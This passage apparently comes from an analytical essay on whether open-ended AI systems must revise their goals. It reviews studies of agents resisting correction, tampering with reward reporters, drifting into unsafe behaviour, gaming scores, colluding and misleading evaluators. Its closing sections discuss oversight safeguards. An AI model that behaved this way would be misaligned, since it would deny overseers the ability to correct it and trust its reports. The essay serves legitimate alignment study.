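Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) appear to offer stronger support for premise 2 in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. They studied rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values can form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. With a fixed rule, an isolated row of w cells must start repeating within 2^w steps.

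Adams and colleagues paired a row called the "organism", whose rule could change, with another called the "environment", whose rule was fixed. They counted the organism as open-ended if its states or its rules continued for more than 2^w steps without repeating, where w is the organism's width, and if no isolated row of that width could produce the same sequence of states under any of the 256 fixed rules.

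They tried three ways of changing the organism's rule. In the state-dependent version, the program counts how often each three-cell pattern occurs in each of the two rows. If a pattern occurs in the organism and is at least as common there as in the environment, the program reverses the outcome for that pattern in the organism's rule. In the second version, the organism copies its rule from the environment's eight cells. In the third, the program reverses outcomes at random. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both conditions. For the state-dependent version, these runs used an environment as wide as the organism.

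| Cells in the organism | Fixed rule | State-dependent rule | Rule copied from the environment | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.0005 |

Copying and random changes worked well for tiny organisms but soon became less effective as they grew. The state-dependent version remained more effective, and its figure rose to 5.34 per cent when the environment was two and a half times as wide as a seven-cell organism.

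Adams and colleagues built their definitions to require a changing rule, so fixed rules score zero by definition, and the zeros are not evidence that fixed rules run out of novelty. They wanted to exclude, as trivial, cases where a short row inside a much longer one goes on for more than 2^w steps under a fixed rule only because complicated patterns keep arriving across its edges.

The function that changes the organism's rule is also fixed. With seven cells in each row, the two rows and the organism's rule have 2²², or about 4.2 million, joint states, so the whole system must start repeating within that many steps. The organism goes longer without repeating than an isolated row does because its environment keeps giving it different inputs. Adams and colleagues accept that open-endedness in their sense can belong only to a part of a larger system. The organism's rules are not aims, since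 nothing in the model scores or selects anything. The result is at least as consistent with overcoming a plateau through a richer environment as through goal revision.

### Growth that no algorithm can track

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, consider systems with infinitely many possible states, in which a program can compute every step. Under a simple definition, such a system is open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. They point out that a program printing all strings in order meets this definition if a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. At some point, the printing program would print a perfect description of any given environment, then immediately print something else.

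They therefore define *strong* open-endedness, in which complexity keeps growing and never falls by much. They also use measures that count random strings as simple, because randomness has no structure. One of these, *sophistication*, divides a short description of a string into a program that captures its pattern and leftover data, and counts only the program. They call a system adapted at a given moment if a short program could work out the environment from the system's state.

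Suppose a system adapts to a changing environment infinitely many times, and its adapted states are strongly open-ended by these measures. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that any algorithm that tries to list the moments at which the system is adapted will find only finitely many of them.

The proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, the millionth moment could be described as "run this algorithm on the number 1,000,000", and every other moment on the list could be described the same way. The algorithm is the same length each time, so only the number grows. Infinitely many of these numbers are random, with no structure of their own, and the corresponding states would have hardly more structure than the algorithm. Complexity would therefore keep falling back, which contradicts strong open-endedness.

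The theorem doesn't support premise 2, because it excludes any algorithm that recognises every adapted state, whether the algorithm uses a fixed test or rewrites its test as it runs. The theorem also isn't about goals, and the system develops by the same rule throughout.

Their one example of strong open-endedness has a constant aim. They adapted it from Gregory Chaitin's mathematical model of evolution, in which the organisms are programs. At each step, the system searches among mutants of the current program for the one that runs longest before halting. This standard never changes, yet complexity grows forever by one of their measures. The example is only a mathematical counterexample to premise 2, because no computer could run it. Running it would require determining which programs never halt, which no algorithm can do in general.

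The theorem covers three measures of complexity. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for every adequate measure, but acknowledge that an algorithm by Charles Bennett poses a challenge to this conjecture.

### What a program gains by rewriting its evaluator

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, analyses agents that can revise everything about themselves, including how they evaluate and improve their own work. Let A be all the answers an agent can look up outside itself, for example in a database. C(A) is the set of yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to A can always answer correctly, given unlimited time and memory. Lu proves that if every revision is a computation using only A, any task the whole process learns to decide was already in C(A).

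The proof describes a fixed program that simulates the agent step by step. The program treats the agent's current evaluator and improvement method as data, which it reads, runs and overwrites. It can therefore decide anything the self-revising agent can.

A defender of premise 2 therefore can't argue that goal revision lets a program decide tasks it otherwise couldn't decide even in principle. The argument has to be about efficiency, which Lu's theorem doesn't address. The theorem covers deterministic programs that give exact answers with no time limit, so an agent could become faster and more useful forever without leaving C(A). New information from outside could take it beyond C(A), whether or not its goals changed.

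One of Lu's experiments used a very small problem in which a learner had to identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher twelve yes-or-no questions. Lu measured how many likely inputs the replies had settled, averaged over the stages before the last reply. After three rounds, different inputs became the most common. The table compares three ways of choosing the questions in the rounds after that change.

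| How the learner chose its questions | Average share of likely inputs settled |
|---|---|
| An order fixed before the rounds began | 9.4% |
| The same starting order, revised in every round | 49.7% |
| One rule applied to the current sample of inputs | 53.2% |

All three had done equally well before the change. Afterwards, the fixed order was nearly useless, and revising it helped a great deal. But the unchanging rule did slightly better than revision, in about a ninth of the computing time, because it used the current inputs to choose each question. The learners revised only their questions, not their aim, and the problem is far simpler than research. Still, the result shows that premise 2 can be true of a frozen list of choices without being true of a fixed rule for making them.

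### Whether people could change the criterion

Even if the criterion has to change, people or institutions could change it while the system only proposes artifacts. EURISKO's user removed rules that had drifted in useless directions, and Avida's researchers added new tasks for its organisms. Scientific communities have revised their own standards for centuries, although a revision often took decades.

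Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system designed for this division of labour, which they call "Scientist AI". Its world model generates causal theories to explain a set of observations, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The system would have no persistent goals and no memory between questions.

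Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program trained only to give accurate probabilities is not. Their Scientist AI does have an objective, since training scores its probabilities. But that objective has a single best solution, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for the effect it might have.

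They argue that such a system could still help with discovery, because scientists can use its probabilities to design experiments. A biologist with three theories of a disease might ask the system what each of two experiments would probably show under each theory, then run the experiment that best distinguishes the theories. If biologists later cared more about ageing than about that disease, they would ask different questions, so the aims of the research would change without any change to the system's objective.

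This is a research plan, so it shows how premise 4 could be false but doesn't demonstrate that it is. A real network would only approximate the best solution. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers.

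A defender of premise 4 can reply that human judgment would become the bottleneck. If a system proposed 10,000 theories a day and fifty scientists could each assess four, they would read 2 per cent of them. Something has to pick that 2 per cent, and if the system does, its own criterion determines what people see. People might also one day be unable to understand what the system produces, like the mouse that Hughes and colleagues imagine watching a system that designs aircraft. The designs may all be new to the mouse, but it can't grasp the principles behind them.

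Revising a criterion takes far fewer judgments than assessing every artifact, so the shortage of time is a weaker objection than it first appears. The fifty scientists could read 200 randomly chosen theories a day, about 6,000 a month, and adjust the criterion at the end of each month. Progress might be slower than if the system adjusted the criterion itself, but that wouldn't establish premise 4, which requires that people can't adjust it well enough.

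The shortage of understanding is more serious. If people can't see why one line of work is more promising than another, the system may be the only one able to suggest a better criterion. It could still leave the decision to people, who can often judge results they don't understand, as when doctors find out whether a drug works without knowing how. Judging results is much harder in pure mathematics, where it may take years of further work to show that a new definition is useful, so premise 4 is most plausible there.

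People also have information that the system may lack. Lu gives the case of a person who privately chooses between two goals, when nothing else the system can observe depends on the choice. No amount of computation can guarantee the right answer without information from that person, though one truthful message is enough. Similarly, a melody machine can't deduce from its own code that listeners have grown tired of hummable tunes. It might find out from sales instead of asking them, but the information would still come from the listeners. When "worthwhile" means worthwhile to people, premise 4 can be backwards.

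### From a new criterion to a new aim

A system that has to change its criterion can still keep its ultimate aim. The fixed-rule melody machine might measure how different two melodies are by comparing their notes. If that stopped producing anything new, it could compare their harmonies instead, and its aim would still be to write new melodies that people can hum. Adopting the piano rule would change that aim.

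In several earlier cases, a working criterion changed while the ultimate aim stayed the same. The program that evolved measures of mathematical interest changed its measure many times under one fixed test. A searcher in a maze can stop using closeness to the exit as a guide and still check whether it has reached the exit. Thermometer makers replaced their definition of temperature but still wanted readings that agreed. These cases support the claim that working criteria often have to change, but they weaken the inference that ultimate aims must change too.

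Defenders of the argument can reply that premise 2 applies to the purpose too, since scientists did drop some definite aims, such as certainty. This is the best historical evidence for step 5. But the theories about invisible particles and fluids appeared while scientists still held the old aims, so those aims didn't prevent them. Astronomers have also kept making discoveries without giving up reliable prediction.

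An experiment on step 5 would need two systems with equal resources, one free to revise only its working criteria and the other free to revise its purpose too. It would also need a way to score them, which raises Worrall's worry about judging progress when every standard can change. Scoring by either the original purpose or the new one would favour the system that held it. If the second system won even by the original purpose, anyone who held that purpose would have had a reason to make the same change as a means to it. The Gödel machine changes its rules in this way, adopting a new rule because the change is justified under the old one.

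Outside observers could score both systems by what they themselves found worth having. If the system with the unchanged purpose stalled while the other continued to impress them, that would be evidence for step 5, at least for that purpose and those observers. The observers' standard would then serve as an outer test, and someone would still have to decide whether that standard could stay fixed.

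## What goal revision does to alignment

A system that revises its own purpose may stop pursuing what its makers intended. But a system can also develop an unintended aim while its written objective stays the same. Suppose a company runs a melody machine to please its customers. The machine might *rewrite its objective*, as the rule-changing machine did when it adopted the piano rule. Its behaviour might *drift* as it learns. For example, if customers praised a few sad melodies in its first week, it might keep imitating them. Or training under a fixed objective might have given it a different goal from the start. If every melody that scored well in training happened to be short, the machine may have learned to aim for short melodies.

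The company would need a different remedy in each case. Locking the scoring rule would prevent a rewrite, but it wouldn't stop the drift towards sad melodies. The preference for short melodies might go unnoticed until a customer asked for a symphony.

### Different goals from a fixed objective

The preference for short melodies is a case of goal misgeneralisation. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, points out that goal misgeneralisation differs from other failures to generalise because the system remains competent. For example, a delivery robot might be trained only in buildings where the post room has a green door. In a new building, it might skilfully carry every parcel past the post room to a broom cupboard with a green door. A robot that could not cope with the new building would bump into walls, and its makers would notice at once.

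Natural selection is the best-known example. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish what an experimenter hopes a search will produce, the pressure that drives the search, and the incentives of the agents it produces. In evolution, the pressure is to survive and reproduce. It gave humans desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that led to survival and reproduction in our ancestors' surroundings. The desires remained when the surroundings changed. People now use birth control, and Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. Selection still favours whatever leaves more descendants, but few people try to have as many children as they can.

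This example shows that a fixed criterion can produce capable agents that don't aim at it, but not how often this will happen in machine learning. Evolution could not test our ancestors on contraceptives before they existed, whereas engineers can invent unfamiliar situations, test a system in them and retrain it. An open-ended system makes this harder because it keeps creating situations that nobody thought to test. Its designers also tend to choose an indirect criterion. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who hopes that intelligence will emerge from a simulated world may reward only survival, which leaves much more room for the agents' aims to differ from the designer's.

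### Whether an agent would rewrite its own goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is to protect their goals. A machine whose goal is to write hummable melodies has a reason to keep that goal, because a future version with a different goal would write fewer of them.

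Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives every history a number between 0 and 1. A *realistic* agent picks the action a with the highest value of

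Qₜ(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′, πₜ₊₁)],

where h is the history so far, h′ is the history after the action and the next observation, and uₜ is the agent's present utility function. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later results. Vₜ is the value of everything that follows, judged by the same uₜ, if the agent's next policy πₜ₊₁ makes the next choice.

Two small changes to this formula produce very different agents. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself.

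Suppose a melody machine averages 0.6 per batch under its present rule. It could install a rule that gives every batch a score of 1. It would then have no reason to write well, and its batches would average 0.1 under the old rule. If γ is 0.9, a steady score is worth ten times the score of a single batch. Counting from the first batch after the change, the three agents would value their options as follows.

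| Agent | Rule that scores future batches | Policy it expects to write them | Keep the old rule | Install the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Present or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Future | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, installing a utility function that is always 1 is an optimal choice. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its goal, so it might wreck that goal by accident. A realistic agent may modify itself, for instance to run faster, but every later version will still choose the best actions according to the original utility function.

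Omohundro's argument therefore holds for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present goal. The proof assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. It also shows only that the agent would keep its utility function, not that it would leave its inputs alone. A realistic chess program rewarded for winning would not switch to a utility function that ignored the game, but it might tamper with the program that reports who won.

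Stability also has drawbacks. If the makers specified the wrong utility function and tried to replace it, a realistic agent would resist, because the replacement would make things worse by its current standard. An agent meant to learn its utility function gradually might modify itself to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues add that exploration typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may also modify itself to stop exploring. In an open-ended system, such an agent could end the search for novelty to protect its aim, unless that aim rewarded finding new things.

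### Goals whose terms lose their meaning

An agent may have to reinterpret its goal even when the goal's wording stays the same. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the agent can no longer use the old definition to judge which states are good. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

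His proposed solution is to translate each state s of the new model into a set of probabilities over states o of the old one. The new utility is then the average

U_new(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U_old(o),

where φ(o | s) is the probability that s corresponds to o. A program looks for the translation, together with one in the other direction, that lets each model predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible.

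He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old inner places. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

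The same translation gives a stranger result if the agent had originally wanted to stand in the second place from the left. Its new utility would be 1 for the second place and about 0.5 for the middle one. Nothing in the original goal made the middle place worth half as much as the second. That value comes from the translation method, and the agent's makers never considered what the middle place should be worth.

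De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem because those inputs stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. He rejects this because the agent's makers care about what happens in the world, and the agent may manipulate a signal that only stands for it. An open-ended system built for scientific discovery would face such crises repeatedly, since its purpose is to replace old models with better ones. Locking its objective would preserve the definition of temperature but wouldn't settle how to apply that definition in a new model.

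### Drift in agents that learn from experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to language-model agents that improve themselves by changing their model weights, notes, tools or workflow.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. In another, a program spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, using ordinary programming exercises. The researchers asked both agents for harmful code before and after these changes. They also tried telling the first agent to treat its notes only as references and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

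| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them into one, favouring the more detailed answers. In one case, it selected code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed messages simulating the communication. Favouring detail helped with ordinary programming, but it made the system more dangerous because it also applied to malware.

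Changing the weights had similar effects. All the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before it trained on its own tasks.

Drift can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. In between, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with success. The researchers tested it with only ten queries every ten rounds, so the size and timing of the drop are approximate, but the agent's logs support their explanation.

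The results on tools show serious security failures, but they are weaker evidence of drift because the failures may have been present before the agents changed. Across eight models and 25 cases, agents that made a tool and later reused it behaved unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. When agents considered adopting software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.28 per cent of it. Telling that model to check for danger raised its refusals to 69.0 per cent.

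In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience with easy problems would undo training. Their agents could solve a mathematics problem by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on a simple problem and 5.0 on a complex one. The researchers trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately. One learned from pairs of good and bad responses (DPO), and the other from rewards for correct answers and tool use (GRPO). They then tested each version on complex problems, with a record of its experience with up to five simple ones in its prompt.

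| Model | Tool use at first | Tool use after five | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The agent in this case seems to have learned a bad lesson from unrepresentative experience. Han and colleagues describe such agents as abandoning alignment for "self-interested strategies", but the figures suggest that the change didn't serve the agent's interests as the experiment defined them. Using the rewards and costs above, the GRPO version would earn about 2.47 per complex problem at first and about 1.97 after five simple ones, because it saved a little on the tool and lost much more through wrong answers.

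Experience did not always weaken the effects of training. In a game for eight agents, collusion paid off only if enough of them joined in. Over three rounds, collusion became more common when it required only two or four agents, and less common when it required six or eight. In a bargaining game, agents trained with DPO to push a number up or down kept to their roles fairly well for six rounds, while untrained agents increasingly broke theirs.

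Both studies measure the loss of trained behaviour, mostly safety behaviour, rather than a change in the ultimate goal. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, the model's weights stayed fixed while the history in its prompt grew. Everitt and colleagues would not count this as self-modification, because they define a policy as a rule that maps whole histories to actions, and that rule stayed the same. The drift resembles novelty search, where a fixed formula ranks candidates differently as the archive fills.

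To show that an agent had revised its ultimate goal, researchers would need to find it pursuing the new goal in varied situations, even when doing so lowers its reward. Shao and colleagues found evidence that some of the drift was not goal revision. They gave seven leading models records of past successes in sales, service, medicine and finance, and the models often chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the company. Without those records, none of the models behaved unsafely in the same cases. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also saw an agent raise its score without doing the intended task, although its objective had not changed. Whether the goal itself has changed makes little difference to someone harmed by the agent's code, but it matters for choosing a remedy.

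### Danger without a change of goal

A system that produces new things can be dangerous even if its objective never changes and it never misgeneralises. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) describe a system whose scientific discoveries include the recipe for a dangerous virus. They argue that people can't reliably foresee such results, because novelty, as Hughes and colleagues define it, means that artifacts keep getting harder to predict.

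Sheth and colleagues add that a reward function normally helps people predict what a system will do, because the system tends to produce whatever earns a high reward. This help is limited, since a spectator can predict that AlphaGo will win but not what its next move will be.

Unpredictable output can be harmless, as an unexpected move in Go is, and people who study a system's earlier artifacts can become better at predicting later ones. But study takes time, and Sheth and colleagues suggest that a system can't be safe, fast and highly novel at once. They support this with examples rather than a proof. Their claim is plausible wherever people have to test artifacts before using them, because a faster or more novel system gives them more to test.

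People may also reach a point where more study no longer helps them understand what a system produces. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse watching a system design aircraft. Even if the system promised never to change its objective, the mouse would understand the designs no better and couldn't tell whether one of the aircraft was about to land on its nest.

### When a changed goal might be better

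A fixed objective is limited by the judgment of the people who wrote it. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss the standard thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that must make as many paperclips as possible and uses up the planet to do so, even though it could understand how trivial its task is. They contrast it with humans, who evolved the ability to reason because it helped them survive and reproduce, but then used it to question their own desires. People came to value justice, art and love for their own sake, and a society devoted to maximum reproduction would have eliminated much of this as inefficient. They conclude that it may be desirable for the agents an open-ended search produces to outgrow the incentives that shaped them.

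A weakness of this comparison is that we judge the result by human values. If natural selection's goal had been to produce as many descendants as possible, contraception would have been a disaster. The makers of an AI system are in the position of natural selection, not of the humans whose aims changed. A system that outgrew its objective might approve of its new aims as much as we approve of ours, while its makers were horrified. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a good outcome is more likely if there are objective moral truths that capable agents could discover by reasoning. But philosophers dispute whether such truths exist, and even if they do, an agent might discover them and not care about them.

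A more modest case for goal revision, which doesn't depend on moral truths, is that a written objective can fail to serve its purpose well. Suppose the melody company's rule measures whether people can hum a tune by testing children from one town. The machine detects that adults elsewhere struggle with the same tunes and proposes a broader test. Adopting it would change the machine's written objective but serve the company's purpose better. The makers might also notice the mistake themselves and want to correct it.

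A realistic agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues would resist both changes, because it judges every replacement by its current rule. Researchers call a system that accepts correction *corrigible*. Such a system might treat its written rule as evidence of what its makers want, so a correction from them would be useful information. Teachable agents partly achieve this by letting a teacher influence their goals. But a system that accepted corrections from anyone would be easy to hijack, so a corrigible system would also need to recognise who had the authority to correct it.

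### Conditions for accepting a change

People who let a system revise its goals need a way to reject bad revisions. The most basic condition is an outer test that the system can't edit, but the system may still be able to influence that test. Sheth and colleagues warn that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them, and that a steady flow of artifacts might gradually change what a society values. A melody machine with no access to its listeners' ratings could still accustom them to shorter tunes. Its makers could guard against this by occasionally consulting people who had never heard its music.

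A second safeguard is human approval. Sheth and colleagues propose that people decide which artifacts a system may build on, with lightweight automatic monitors checking everything and passing doubtful cases to more careful reviewers. Ecoffet and colleagues see some hope that such selection can work, since breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. They also mention cane toads, which people released in Australia to control a pest. The toads had no effect on it and did great damage to other wildlife.

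*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's notes. The agent can propose a change to its memory, but a separate process checks the change for consistency before saving it. This might have caught the lesson about refunds. The design also removes notes that the agent hasn't successfully retrieved for a long time. This could be risky, because it might delete a warning about an emergency that rarely happens.

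Approval is less risky if people can reverse it. Deleting an agent's notes is easy, and agents without notes behaved safely in the cases that Shao and colleagues tested. Undoing changes to a model's weights is harder, as the weak effect of extra safety training suggests, so developers should keep a copy of every earlier version. But restoring an old version doesn't undo what the new one has already done. A company that cancels a bad refund rule, for example, may not recover the money it paid out.

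For this reason, people also need to limit what a system can do while they evaluate a change. Sheth and colleagues recommend preventing actions that could have catastrophic results nobody can yet anticipate, and running risky explorations in realistic simulations. But Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures when agents move from simulation to the real world, because the simulation left out something important. People would therefore still need to run a limited real-world trial before giving the system more freedom.

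### What overseers would have to check

The higher a system is on the ladder of goal changes, the less its overseers can settle in advance.

| Level | What the system can change | What overseers would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its outputs | Whether the outputs are safe, and whether training produced the intended goal |
| 1 | Subgoals | Whether pursuing a subgoal does harm, and whether the system drops it once it stops helping |
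| 2 | Goals from a given space | Whether the space contains goals the system should never pursue |
| 3 | The goal space | Each new kind of goal, before the system practises it |
| 4 | Its measure of what is worth pursuing | Which candidates the old and new measures rank differently, and whether the outer test still works |
| 5 | What used to be the outer test | Whether people endorse the new aim by a standard the system did not write or influence |

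Overseers would have to keep the earlier checks as they add new ones, because a system that can invent new goals may still pursue an old one harmfully. They would also have to repeat all of these checks at every level, since an agent that learns from experience may pass a test in round 50 and fail it in round 60.

At level 2, people can do much of the alignment work before the system starts. If a robot's goals are positions for a block on a table, they can exclude every position close to someone's hand. At level 3, they can't exclude a dangerous kind of goal that nobody has thought of, so they need to see each new kind as it appears. A system that invented thousands a day would need automatic monitors, which might also fail to detect a danger that nobody had thought of.

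At level 4, overseers can score the same candidates with the old and new measures and study where the results differ. When hyperagents rewrote their procedure for choosing parents, for example, people could have compared which agents each version chose. If they missed a problem, the outer test would still limit the damage, provided it covered that harm. A test of coding ability would not detect that the system had begun to favour agents that ignored security.

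At level 5, the old test can show that the aim has changed but not whether the change is an improvement, because it would penalise good and bad departures alike. People would need to understand the new aim well enough to foresee what the system would do to pursue it, and be able to restore the old one. If they can't do both, they have good reason to let the system propose a new aim but not adopt it.
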